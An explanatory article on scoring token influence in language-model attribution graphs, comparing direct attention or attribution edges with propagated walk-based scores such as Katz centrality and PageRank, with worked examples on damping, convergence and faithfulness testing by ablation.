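# Direct and propagated influence on token graphs: Katz centrality and walk-based scores in explaining language models

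## What are a token graph, a direct-edge score and a propagated score?

A token graph represents which pieces of text a language model draws on while it processes other pieces. Its nodes are usually tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, but they can also be sentences or internal features of the model. Each edge has a direction and a weight that measures how much one node draws on another. Researchers build token graphs mainly to explain a model's outputs by finding which parts of the input they depended on.

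The quickest way to get such an explanation is to look up the edge between the answer and each input token. This gives each token a direct-edge, or one-hop, score. A propagated score also counts influence that arrives through intermediate nodes, as when an answer draws on a word whose internal representation already contains information from an earlier word. The standard example is Katz centrality, a measure from social network research that discounts influence for every hop it travels. Direct and propagated scores can rank the same tokens very differently.

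### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 28 of them in a small model such as Qwen3-1.7B. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens' vectors, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

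An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. For token i, a head computes a weight for every token j that i can attend to. A function called softmax makes these weights positive and scales them to sum to 1. The head then multiplies a vector from each of those tokens by its weight and adds up the results. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) writes this as r_i = Σ_j A[i,j] v_j, where A[i,j] is the weight and v_j is the vector from token j, and describes the operation as moving information from one token to another. An attention weight is thus a token's share in a mixture, which may or may not also measure its influence.

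Through a residual connection, each layer adds its output to a token's vector instead of overwriting it. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A token's content can therefore reach the top of the model at its own position even if no attention head reads it, and a graph that contains only attention weights omits this path.

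Models that generate text from left to right also have a causal mask, which sets each token's weight on later tokens to zero. The first token can therefore draw only on itself, with weight 1.

Write A[i,j] for the weight with which node i draws on node j. Row i then lists everything that i draws on, and column j lists everything that draws on j. Here is an invented attention matrix for three tokens under a causal mask:

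| | draws on token 1 | draws on token 2 | draws on token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Each row sums to 1, which makes the matrix row-stochastic. Columns have no fixed total.

Papers differ in which way they draw the arrows. *Geometry of Reason* (2026) treats A[i,j] as the weight from token i to token j, whereas *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws the arrow from j to i, the direction in which information flows. The matrix entries are the same under both conventions, so the difference is harmless as long as one works from the matrix rather than the arrows.

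### Four graphs that are easy to confuse

**One attention matrix.** The simplest token graph has one node per token and takes its edge weights from the attention matrix of a single head, or from the average over several heads. It has self-loops because tokens attend to themselves. A causal mask rules out all other cycles, since every remaining edge leads from a later token to an earlier one. In the example, a walk that reaches token 1 can repeat that token's self-loop indefinitely without losing weight. Deleting the diagonal removes the self-loops and limits every walk among n tokens to n − 1 hops, but the rows then no longer sum to 1.

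Without a causal mask, two tokens can attend to each other, and longer cycles can also form. This is normal in image models and in diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several rounds instead of writing it left to right. *DAWN* (2026), a method for speeding up diffusion language models, builds such a graph at every round. It averages attention over all heads and the last few layers, ignores the diagonal and keeps only the edges above a threshold.

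A real model applies a different attention matrix at each layer, so *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) unrolls the graph over layers. Each token gets a separate node at every layer, with edges from each layer to the one below. To represent the residual connection, the paper replaces each attention matrix A with 0.5A + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix. This gives half of a token's weight to attention and half to the token's own previous state. The even split is a convention, and nothing in the model guarantees that the two contributions are equally large.

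*RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) uses the same construction for models with a causal mask, after averaging the heads. Node (ℓ, i) is token i after layer ℓ, and it draws on node (ℓ − 1, j) for every j ≤ i. With 28 layers and 200 tokens, the graph has 29 × 200 = 5,800 nodes, and every route from an input token to the answer has exactly 28 edges. The graph is acyclic, meaning that no walk returns to its start. Even when a token attends to itself, the edge connects two different nodes, one layer apart.

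In the single-matrix graph, a second hop reuses the weights of the first, although the model applied that matrix only once. In the unrolled graph, the second hop uses the weights of the layer below, in the order in which the model computed them. The two are easy to confuse because the unrolled graph can be collapsed into a token-by-token table. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (El, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) does this for small transformers that classify the nodes of a network. It averages the heads and multiplies the matrices of successive layers, so that entry [i,k] of the product sums, over every intermediate j, i's attention to j in layer 2 times j's attention to k in layer 1. The product looks like an attention matrix, but with two or more layers its entries are already propagated scores.

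**The graph of generated text.** This graph has no layers, and its edges follow the order of the text. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) divide the prompt and the generated text into nodes, which are sentences in their experiments. The edge weights need not come from attention. They can be found, for example, by replacing an earlier sentence and measuring how much the log-probability of a generated sentence drops. Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero and divide each row by its sum. Prompt sentences have empty rows because the model did not generate them. Each generated sentence is linked only to earlier sentences, so the graph has no self-loops or cycles. Its intermediate nodes are readable text, such as a line of working in a maths problem.

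*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) builds a graph of a language model's features, which are patterns of activity inside the model. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as "say a word starting with D". The paper uses a substitute model that replaces the feed-forward blocks with more interpretable components. The graph's nodes are the features active on a given prompt, the input tokens, the candidate outputs, and "error nodes" for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. An edge is the linear direct effect of one node on another, with the attention patterns held fixed.

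Such effects can be negative, so before computing influence Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values (or set negative effects to zero) and scale each node's inputs to sum to 1. They index the matrix by target and then source, as A is here. Edges come only from earlier layers and from the same or earlier positions, so there are no cycles or self-loops. Edges can also skip layers, so routes differ in length. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, and people nearly always read a pruned version of the graph.

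| Graph | Node | Edge weight | Self-loops | Longer cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attention matrix | token | attention weight | yes, unless deleted | only without a causal mask |
| Unrolled over layers | token at a layer | attention weight plus residual share | no | no |
| Generated text | token or sentence | attribution score | no | no |
| Internal features | feature, input token, error node or output | linear direct effect | no | no |

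### Direct-edge scores

*Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual ways to read a single attention matrix. A row shows how much one token attends to each token. In the example, the row for token 3 is 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. A column shows how much each token attends to a given one, and the sum of that column is a rough measure of the given token's importance to the whole text.

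In the example, the column sums are 1.4, 1.3 and 0.3, so token 1 ranks first. But most of its total is the weight of 1 that the mask forces it to place on itself. Without the diagonal, the sums are 0.4, 0.6 and 0, and token 2 ranks first. Even a direct-edge score can therefore depend on whether it includes self-loops. Column sums are also vulnerable to attention sinks, a few positions that attract a large share of all attention for reasons that seem to have little to do with their meaning. *DAWN* documents these sinks in diffusion models. It marks a position as a sink when its average incoming attention exceeds a threshold, and filters it out.

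Often we want to sum over only some of the readers. A baseline in *GraphGhost* (2025) averages the heads of the final layer, then sums the attention each input token receives from all the answer tokens. Walker and Ewetz use the name "row attribution" for the similar method that is standard for generated text. It adds the rows of the output tokens we want to explain and discards the entries that belong to other generated tokens. In a feature graph, the direct score of a feature is its edge to the output.

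The remaining choice is how to combine layers. Jin and colleagues average the heads and then take the strongest weight from the answer position to a token at any layer. *RePPL* (2025) takes the maximum over both heads and layers, and also tries a plain average. The maximum and the average can differ greatly. If the answer position attends to a token with weight 0.6 in one layer out of 28 and gives it zero weight in the others, the maximum is 0.6 and the average is about 0.02.

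A propagated score also includes the influence that reaches a node along walks through other nodes. A walk is a sequence of edges, possibly with repeats. Its length is the number of hops, and its weight is the product of the edge weights. In the three-token example, token 3 draws on token 1 with a direct weight of only 0.1, but the walk from 3 through 2 to 1 has weight 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Erel and colleagues give a similar example with five tokens. Token 4 attends mostly to token 0, and token 0 attends mostly to token 3, so the row of token 4 does not show its strong indirect connection to token 3.

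### How to test a score

A graph score is a prediction about the model, which we test by intervening on the model itself. Faithfulness is the agreement between scores and the measured effects of interventions.

The basic intervention is ablation. In the simplest version, described by Ferrando and colleagues, the experimenter removes token i, runs the model again, and takes the drop in the probability of the original output as the importance of i. Removing a token shifts everything after it, so many experimenters replace it instead. Abnar and Zuidema substitute a marker for an unknown word. Jin and colleagues swap a letter for an unused letter, or a filler word for another filler word. Ablating a feature means switching it off and measuring the change in the output or in later features.

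Ablation requires a forward pass per token, which took 4.4 seconds per prompt for Qwen3-1.7B in the setup of Jin and colleagues, while the fastest graph scores take around a millisecond. Ablation is also noisy: when Jin and colleagues replaced each token twice, with different random substitutes, the two sets of effects had a correlation of only 0.59 to 0.71. Averaging the two sets reduces the noise, but by their rough estimate even an ideal score could reach a correlation of only about 0.86 to 0.91 with the average.

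The correlation used here is Spearman's, which compares rankings. We rank the tokens by score and again by measured effect, and let d be the difference between a token's two ranks. If there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of tokens. A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and values near 0 mean there is no consistent relation. For example, if a score swaps the middle two of four tokens, then Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.8. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change ρ, because the order stays the same.

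Abnar and Zuidema used raw attention as a direct score in a six-layer model, without a causal mask, that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They took the scores from the attention row of the special token whose final state feeds the classifier. Over 2,000 sentences, the mean correlation between these scores and the ablation effects was 0.69 in layer 1, −0.11 in layer 3 and 0.29 in layer 6, so a direct score can look good or useless depending on the layer.

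A fairly crude score can also produce a high ρ. In the synthetic retrieval tasks of Jin and colleagues, an indicator that only marks which tokens belong to the relevant records, without ranking those tokens, reaches a ρ of 0.65 to 0.70.

Deletion curves test a ranking by removing inputs cumulatively. Walker and Ewetz replace the highest-scoring prompt sentence, measure the probability of the original output, and repeat with the next sentence down the ranking. They plot the probability against the share of the prompt removed. A good ranking makes the curve fall early, so a smaller area under it counts as higher faithfulness.

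The two tests can give different results when inputs are redundant. If a prompt states the same fact twice, ablating either statement alone may change almost nothing, so both look unimportant, but a deletion curve falls once both are gone. Ameisen and colleagues make a similar point about features, noting that several mechanisms often contribute in parallel, so one can matter without being strictly necessary. However, the later steps of a deletion curve give the model a prompt with most of its content missing, and some of the fall may be due to the unusual input rather than the lost information.

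## How does Katz's recursion combine direct and multi-hop influence?

In the early 1950s, researchers who studied small groups often measured status by asking each member to choose others and counting the choices each person received. Katz (1953) proposed what became Katz centrality in *A New Status Index Derived from Sociometric Analysis* because this count ignores who does the choosing. A choice should count for more when it comes from someone whom many others chose than from someone nobody chose, and the chooser's own status depends in turn on who chose them.

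Katz illustrated the problem with an invented group of six, whose members might have answered the question of who really knows what is going on:

| Person | Chosen by | Votes | Katz's score (α = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | D, F | 2 | 13 |
| B | C | 1 | 1 |
| C | B | 1 | 1 |
| D | C, E, F | 3 | 11.4 |
| E | D | 1 | 6.2 |
| F | A, B, C, E | 4 | 12.6 |

Person A has only two votes, but they come from the two most popular members, so A moves from third place to first. B, C and E have one vote each, but E's comes from D, while B and C have only each other's, so E ends up with about six times their score. Katz judged these changes to be improvements by looking at the network. The group was invented, so there was no independent measure of status to check them against.

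### The recursion

Treat a vote by i for j as an edge with A[i,j] = 1. The score of node j is then

x_j = β_j + α Σ_i A[i,j] x_i

where β_j is a base amount that j gets regardless of anyone's score, and the sum runs over every node i that draws on j. The damping parameter α sets how much of a voter's own score the vote passes on.

Katz treated α as roughly the probability that a single link works, for example that a rumour passes from one person to the next. If each link works independently with the same probability, a chain of k links works with probability αᵏ. Katz admitted that this assumption was untrue but defended it as a reasonable first approximation.

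Versions of Katz centrality differ in the base amount they give each node. In Katz's original index, as MathWorld writes it, the base is α times the number of direct votes. Person A therefore gets ½ × 2 = 1 for the votes, plus ½ × (11.4 + 12.6) = 12 for the voters' scores. Many later versions give every node a base of 1. *Eigenvector-like measures of centrality for asymmetric relations* (Bonacich and Lloyd, 2001) shows that this change adds 1 to every score, so the ranking stays the same.

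The definition looks circular, since each score depends on other scores. We can unwind it by substituting the right-hand side into itself. With a base of 1 everywhere, and Aᵀ for A with its rows and columns swapped, the recursion is x = 1 + αAᵀx. Repeated substitution gives

x = 1 + αAᵀ1 + α²(Aᵀ)²1 + α³(Aᵀ)³1 + ...

where 1 stands for a list of ones. The second term counts direct votes, the third counts votes for one's voters, and so on.

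### Why matrix powers add up walks

Matrix multiplication gives A²[i,j] = Σ_m A[i,m] A[m,j]. Each product in this sum is the weight of one two-hop walk from i through m to j, and it is zero if either edge is missing. A²[i,j] is therefore the total weight of all two-hop walks from i to j.

The same reasoning applies to walks of any length. Every walk of k + 1 hops from i to j consists of a k-hop walk from i to some node m, followed by one edge from m to j. Since Aᵏ⁺¹[i,j] = Σ_m Aᵏ[i,m] A[m,j], the sum includes each walk exactly once. If all edges have weight 1, as in Katz's example, Aᵏ[i,j] is the number of k-hop walks from i to j.

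Zamora-López and Gilson (2023), in *An integrative dynamical perspective for graph theory*, interpret these entries physically. If node j receives a brief push of size 1, and each node's next state is the weighted sum of the current states of the nodes it draws on, then Aᵏ[i,j] is the response at node i after k steps. They stress that using matrix powers assumes this kind of spreading, which may not suit the real system.

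Discounting each hop by α and adding up all lengths gives the walk-sum matrix W = αA + α²A² + α³A³ + .... We don't have to add the terms one at a time, because there is a closed form. Wyss-Gallifent (2023), in *Leontief Input-Output Models*, derives it by multiplying a partial sum by I − αA, so that all the middle terms cancel:

(I − αA)(I + αA + α²A² + ... + αⁿAⁿ) = I − αⁿ⁺¹Aⁿ⁺¹

If the last term shrinks to zero as n grows, the full series is the inverse of I − αA. This is the matrix version of 1 + x + x² + ... = 1/(1 − x), and it holds when α is below a limit set by the graph's largest eigenvalue. The series starts with I, which stands for walks of zero hops, so we subtract it to get

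W = (I − αA)⁻¹ − I

For example, exactly one chain of each length ends at person B, because B can be reached only from person C, and C only from B. The series for B's score is therefore ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ... = 1.

### A four-token example

Suppose a prompt contains two tokens, p1 and p2. The model generates an intermediate token g and then an answer a, with these weights:

| | draws on p1 | draws on p2 | draws on g | draws on a |
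|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| g | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |

p2 has a higher direct score for the answer (0.3) than p1 (0.1). But the answer depends most on g, and g depends almost entirely on p1.

Only two walks have two hops. The walk from a through g to p1 has weight 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the walk from a through g to p2 has weight 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. No walk has three hops, because the prompt tokens draw on nothing. A³ is therefore zero, and with α = 1 the inverse of I − A is exactly I + A + A². The answer's row of W is:

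| | One hop | Two hops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| p2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| g | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

Now p1 leads p2 by 0.64 to 0.36. These two scores sum to 1 because the rows of g and a each sum to 1, α is 1, and every walk eventually ends in the prompt, so we can read them as shares of the answer. All of g's 0.6 passes on to p1 and p2, so adding it to their scores would count the same influence twice.

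The calculation assumes that whatever a takes from g contains p1 and p2 in the same nine-to-one ratio as g itself. If the answer depended only on the part of g that came from p2, the true influence of p1 would be much smaller, but the edge weights would be the same.

### Pair scores and node scores

The entry W[a,p1] is a pairwise score that measures the influence of one token on another. Katz centrality gives each token a node score by summing its column of W. In the example, the column sums are 0.9 + 0.64 = 1.54 for p1 and 0.1 + 0.36 = 0.46 for p2.

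Column sums and the answer's own row can give different impressions of what propagation changes. If we sum the columns of A, which contains only direct edges, p1 already leads by 1.0 to 0.4, because its column includes the weight of 0.9 from g. Propagation changes the leader only in the answer's row. We should therefore read that row to explain one answer, and use column sums to measure a token's influence on the whole text.

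A node's column sum measures the influence it exerts, and its row sum measures the influence it receives. The direct row sums of g and a are both 1, so they don't distinguish the two nodes. In W, g's row sums to 1 and a's to 1.6. With α = 1, these sums are the average number of hops back to the prompt. From a, 40% of the weight reaches the prompt in one hop and 60% in two, so the average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6.

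Bonacich and Lloyd connect the rows and columns of the inverse matrix using Friedkin and Johnsen's model of opinion change, in which each person's attitude mixes their initial attitude with the attitudes of others. Each row gives how much everyone's initial attitude contributes to one person's final attitude. The column sums measure each person's power over the group.

Katz centrality can measure either the influence a token exerts or the influence it receives, and it is easy to compute the wrong one. For directed graphs, the *katz_centrality* function in the Python library NetworkX follows incoming edges, so users who want outgoing edges must reverse the graph first. The default measures influence exerted if edges run from each token to the tokens it draws on, and influence received if they follow the flow of information. Erel and colleagues compute both scores for attention matrices, normalising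 the columns and transposing the matrix to get influence received.

The recursion can also produce the row of W for a single answer. According to Vigna's *Spectral Ranking* (2009), the sociologist Charles Hubbell replaced Katz's uniform base in 1965 with a base that can differ from node to node. If we give the answer a base of 1 and every other node a base of 0, the score of each earlier node j equals W[a,j].

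### Why the sum ends on an acyclic graph

The series in the four-token example stopped after two terms, and on every acyclic graph it stops after finitely many. We can list the nodes so that each one draws only on earlier nodes. Every hop then moves to an earlier node, so a walk among n nodes has at most n − 1 hops. Aᵏ contains only zeros once k exceeds the length of the longest walk, so the sum is finite for every α, including α ≥ 1.

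In one of Bonacich and Lloyd's small networks, two people choose a third, who chooses a fourth, who chooses a fifth. With a base of 1, the fifth person's score is the finite sum 1 + α + α² + 2α³. In another network, four people choose each other in a ring and an outsider chooses one of them. The scores in the ring have the factor 1/(1 − α⁴), because each trip around it multiplies a walk's weight by α⁴ and a walk can make any number of trips. At α = 1 the sum is infinite.

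Graphs unrolled over layers, graphs of generated text and feature graphs are acyclic, so they have this guarantee. A single attention matrix with a causal mask lacks it only because tokens attend to themselves. A self-loop of weight w lets a walk stay at a node for any number of steps, which multiplies the weight passing through that node by 1 + αw + α²w² + ... = 1/(1 − αw). For the first token, whose self-loop has weight 1, the factor is 1/(1 − α), which is 2 at α = 0.5, 10 at α = 0.9, and infinite at α = 1.

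Self-loops can distort the comparison between tokens even when the sum is finite. In the three-token attention matrix from the previous section, with α = 0.5 and the diagonal deleted, token 3's propagated scores are 0.095 for token 1 and 0.30 for token 2. With the diagonal kept, they are 0.28 and 0.54. Token 1 goes from about a third of token 2's score to about half, although no edge between different tokens has changed. Katz avoided this by setting the diagonal to zero.

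### Three ways to compute the scores

Inverting I − αA gives the influence of every node on every other node. For a general matrix, the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of nodes. A single set of scores can be found by solving one system of linear equations, as Katz did for the group of six, without computing powers of A or the full inverse.

We can often leave the prompt nodes out of the matrix inversion. In Walker and Ewetz's graphs, the attribution table has one block, P, for how generated nodes depend on the prompt and another, G, for how they depend on earlier generated nodes. The propagated prompt scores are α(I − αG)⁻¹P. With 1,000 prompt nodes and 50 generated sentences, the matrix to invert is 50 by 50.

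**Repeated multiplication** starts with the base amounts and applies the recursion to every node, round after round. Each round adds walks one hop longer and takes about one multiplication per edge. NetworkX uses this method and by default fails if the scores haven't settled within 1,000 rounds.

On a graph with cycles, the number of rounds depends on α and on the precision we want. Franceschet (2010), in *PageRank*, reports that Google's PageRank, a close relative of Katz centrality, takes 43 rounds to reach three digits of accuracy and 142 to reach ten, with a damping factor of 0.85. Smaller weights reduce the number of rounds needed. In a sparse four-node example from Wyss-Gallifent, the sum of the terms up to the fifth power matches the inverse to four decimal places. On an acyclic graph, the result is exact once the number of rounds reaches the length of the longest walk.

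On an acyclic graph, we can compute the scores in one pass, starting at the answer with a score of 1 and working backwards. Each node passes its score, multiplied by α and the edge weight, to the nodes it draws on. It does this only after receiving all contributions from later nodes. In the four-token example, the answer a first passes 0.1 to p1, 0.3 to p2 and 0.6 to g. Then g passes on 0.54 and 0.06, which completes the calculation. The pass uses each edge once and gives the same scores as the matrix inverse.

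For a graph unrolled over layers, one ordered pass takes far less computation than a general inversion. The earlier example has 5,800 nodes and 28 × 20,100 = 562,800 edges, so one pass takes about 560,000 multiplications. A general inversion that doesn't use the graph's structure takes on the order of 5,800³, or about 195 billion.

| Method | Result | Approximate work | Cycles allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
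| Matrix inversion | all pairs | nodes cubed | yes, for small enough α |
| Repeated multiplication | scores for one choice of base amounts | edges × rounds | yes, for small enough α |
| One ordered pass | scores for one answer | edges | no |

The ordered pass is the obvious choice for one answer on an acyclic graph. Inversion is worth the extra work when we want to compare many answers or look at all pairs.

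### The same algebra in economics and bargaining

Economists had been using the same inverse before Katz. Leontief (1973), in *Structure of the World Economy*, explains that the chemical industry uses coal directly as a raw material and indirectly through electricity. The total coal needed for a given output of chemicals is the sum of the coal used along the whole supply chain. If M lists the inputs needed per unit of each product and d is the final demand, total production p satisfies p = Mp + d, so p = (I − M)⁻¹d.

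In Wyss-Gallifent's example with three industries, making one unit of product 1 directly requires 0.25 units of product 3. But delivering one extra unit of product 1 to customers requires 0.61 more units of product 3, because making the other inputs also uses product 3. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes official tables of this kind, and the derivation in BEA (2018) uses the inverse to find how much each industry must produce per dollar of final demand.

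According to Vigna, Hubbell drew on the analogy with Leontief when he generalised the base amount. Franceschet even counts Leontief among the forerunners of PageRank, which Vigna calls a red herring because Leontief was modelling the flow of unlike goods, not trying to rank them. Multiplying weights along a path is also better justified in input-output tables, because their weights are quantities of real inputs per unit of output, whereas an attention weight is only a share in a mixture.

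In *Power and Centrality* (1987), Bonacich generalised Katz's index by allowing the damping parameter to be negative. When it is negative, walks of even length lower a node's score. This suits bargaining, where people benefit from dealing with partners who have few alternatives. Suppose five people in a line can make profitable deals only with their neighbours. The middle person and their two neighbours each have two partners, so they tie on direct links. Four two-hop walks start from the middle person and three from each of these neighbours, so a positive parameter ranks the middle person first and a negative one ranks the neighbours first. In an experiment by Cook and colleagues that Bonacich reanalysed, the neighbours did better, taking an average of about 14 of the 24 points in their deals with the middle person.

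Token graphs can also have negative edge weights, where one feature suppresses another. The walk-sum can handle these with a positive α. If g drew on p1 with weight −0.9 in the four-token example, the score of p1 would be 0.1 − 0.54 = −0.44. Taking absolute values first, as Ameisen and colleagues do in their feature graphs, would return the score to 0.64 and hide that the two routes work against each other.

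## What does the damping parameter change?

Damping multiplies a walk's weight by α for every hop, so a small α favours direct edges and a large α favours long chains. This can change which token comes first. In the four-token example, the answer's scores for the two prompt tokens become

p1: 0.1α + 0.54α²

p2: 0.3α + 0.06α²

| α | p1 | p2 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.042 | 0.062 | p2 |
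| 0.4 | 0.126 | 0.130 | p2 |
| 0.5 | 0.185 | 0.165 | p1 |
| 0.85 | 0.475 | 0.298 | p1 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | p1 |

The two scores are equal when 0.48α = 0.2, or α ≈ 0.417. With the same edge weights, an analyst will report that the answer depends most on p2 at α = 0.4 but on p1 at α = 0.5, so a result at one value of α is incomplete until someone has checked others.

The ranking in Katz's own example is almost as sensitive to α. Person A overtakes person F only when α reaches about 0.47, just below the 0.5 that Katz used. *Scalable Katz Ranking Computation in Large Static and Dynamic Graphs* (2018) uses a common default, 1 divided by one more than the largest number of links at any node, because it guarantees convergence and is easy to compute. In Katz's group, where nobody has more than four votes, this default gives α = 0.2 and leaves F in first place.

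When walks can be longer, the top-ranked node can change more than once as α varies. In *The effect of the Katz parameter on node ranking*, Rehm, Matar and colleagues (2022) construct a small network in which three nodes each rank first over a different range of α. One has the most one-hop walks, another the most two-hop walks and the third the most three-hop walks. They also rank 99 medical conditions in a NASA model of astronaut health, where an edge is the probability that one condition progresses to another. Lowering α from 1 to 0.4 left the top two conditions in place, but the tenth rose to eighth and the ninth dropped out of the top ten.

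### The upper bound on α

On a graph with cycles, α also has to be small enough for the sum over walks to be finite. To find the limit, take an eigenvector of A, which is a list of numbers v that A only rescales: Av = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. Applying A repeatedly gives Aᵏv = λᵏv, so the walk-sum acts on v as

(αλ + α²λ² + α³λ³ + ...) v

This is a geometric series. If λ is the largest eigenvalue in size, the series converges only when αλ < 1, so α must be below 1/λ. The condition is also sufficient, because no other eigenvalue gives a series that shrinks more slowly. (Some matrices have too few eigenvectors for this argument. Their terms contain extra factors that grow like a power of k, but the exponential decay of (αλ)ᵏ outweighs them.)

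In Katz's group of six, λ is about 1.68, so α must stay below about 0.59. For a row-stochastic matrix, λ is exactly 1, so the bound is α < 1. λ is 1 because multiplying a list by such a matrix replaces each number with a weighted average of the list, which can't exceed the largest number, and a list of ones stays the same.

The eigenvalues of a causal attention matrix are its diagonal entries, because everything above the diagonal is zero. In the three-token matrix from the first section, they are 1, 0.7 and 0.3. Deleting the diagonal makes all the eigenvalues zero, which removes the bound, as in every acyclic graph.

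### The two limits

Consider first what happens as α approaches zero in the series for the node scores:

x = 1 + αAᵀ1 + α²(Aᵀ)²1 + ...

Subtracting 1 from every score and dividing by α doesn't change the order of the nodes. This leaves Aᵀ1 plus terms that go to zero as α does, so in the limit the nodes are ranked by the column sums of A, which are the direct-edge scores. At exactly α = 0 all nodes tie, so we have to take the limit to get a ranking.

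As α approaches 1/λ, the ranking approaches that of eigenvector centrality, in which a node's score is proportional to the weighted sum of the scores of the nodes that draw on it, with no base amount. We can split the list of ones into parts along the eigenvectors of Aᵀ, and the recursion multiplies the part with eigenvalue μ by 1/(1 − αμ). As α nears 1/λ, this factor grows without limit for the largest eigenvalue, λ, and stays finite for the others, so the leading eigenvector comes to determine the ranking.

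In *On the limiting behavior of parameter-dependent network centrality measures*, Benzi and Klymko (2013) prove both limits for directed networks in which every node can reach every other. How quickly the scores approach the upper limit as α increases depends on the gap between the largest eigenvalue and the next. With λ = 1 and α = 0.9, the factor for a part with eigenvalue 0.5 is 0.18 times that of the leading part, but for a part with eigenvalue 0.95 it is 0.69 times. Based on tests on real networks, Benzi and Klymko recommend setting α between 0.5 and 0.9 times the bound. Outside that range, the rankings were close to one of the two limits, which take less computation to find directly.

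Eigenvector centrality can be a poor choice even where it exists. In Katz's group, B and C receive votes only from each other, and eigenvector centrality gives both a score of zero. *Localization of eigenvector centrality in networks with a cut vertex* (2018) describes networks in which the leading eigenvector concentrates on part of the graph, and argues that Katz centrality is more robust because it also includes the other eigenvectors.

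Causal token graphs don't meet Benzi and Klymko's condition for the upper limit, because an earlier token can't depend on a later one. These graphs are acyclic, so α has no upper bound, and the longest walks dominate the scores as α grows. In the four-token example, the ratio of p1's score to p2's rises towards 0.54/0.06 = 9.

### How many hops a given α allows

On a row-stochastic graph where walks never end, the k-hop walks from any node have a total weight of αᵏ. The average number of hops, weighted in this way, is

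(α + 2α² + 3α³ + ...) / (α + α² + α³ + ...) = 1/(1 − α)

| α | Average hops | Share of weight in one-hop walks | Share beyond ten hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 6.7 | 15% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 5% | 60% |

The conventional 0.85 therefore puts most of the weight on indirect influence. But the formula overstates the average when walks can end. In the four-token example, the average for walks starting at the answer is 1.3 hops at α = 0.85, because no walk is longer than two.

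### PageRank is the same inverse

PageRank imagines a web surfer who follows a random link from the current page with probability α and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run. Let P be the row-stochastic matrix of link probabilities and u the list of jump probabilities. The scores, written as a row π, satisfy

π = (1 − α)u + απP, so π = (1 − α)u(I − αP)⁻¹

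Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, apply this formula to graphs of attention weights. It uses the same inverse as the walk-sum, and random restarts provide the damping. If every restart returns to the answer a, the score of an earlier token j is (1 − α)W[a,j], so earlier tokens rank in the same order as in the answer's row of W.

On the web, PageRank differs from Katz centrality because it divides each page's score among its links. In an attention matrix, softmax has already made each token's weights sum to 1, so this division changes nothing. With uniform jumps, the PageRank scores of n tokens are therefore their Katz scores multiplied by (1 − α)/n, and the two rankings are identical.

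The choice of α remains unsettled despite PageRank's long use. In *PageRank and rank-reversal dependence on the damping factor* (2012), Son, Christensen and colleagues ranked 281,903 pages of Stanford University's website. Raising α from 0.85 to 0.95 reversed the order of about 4% of all pairs of pages. Rankings were most stable around 0.65, though Son and colleagues did not know whether this would hold for other networks. *PureRank* (2025) calls the choice "delicate and debated" and cites a proposal by Avrachenkov and colleagues to use about 0.5 for reasons of fairness.

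### Why causal attention needs restarts

Without α, the walker would follow attention weights forever, and its long-run shares would satisfy π = πA. Under a causal mask, these shares would be the same for every text and therefore useless.

The proof starts from the last token, n. No other token can attend to token n, so its share satisfies π_n = π_n A[n,n]. Softmax gives some weight to every token that n can attend to, so A[n,n] is below 1, and π_n must be zero. Token n − 1 can receive weight only from itself and from token n, whose share is zero, so its share is zero by the same argument. Repeating this down to token 2 leaves the entire share to token 1, which attends only to itself, with weight 1.

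In the three-token matrix, a walker who starts at token 3 has a 10% chance of having reached token 1 after one hop, 31% after two, 50% after three and 96% after ten. Erel and colleagues point out that mixing in the identity matrix to represent residual connections slows the approach to the steady state but doesn't change it. They add restarts before computing TokenRank, their steady-state score.

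Restarts stop the first token from taking everything, but it can still take most of the total. These are the PageRank shares for the three-token matrix with uniform jumps:

| α | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45.7% | 34.7% | 19.6% |
| 0.85 | 72.5% | 20.8% | 6.7% |
| 0.95 | 88.7% | 8.9% | 2.3% |

On the web, groups of pages that link only to each other cause a similar problem. *Distribution of PageRank Mass Among Principle Components of the Web* (2007) shows that these groups take all of the score at α = 1, although the rest of the web keeps a large share until α is very close to 1. *A singular perturbation approach for choosing PageRank damping factor* reports that at α = 0.85, the part of the web containing these groups already had 1.95 times its proportional share in one dataset and 3.44 times in another. The first token traps score more strongly than these groups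 do, because every other token links to it directly.

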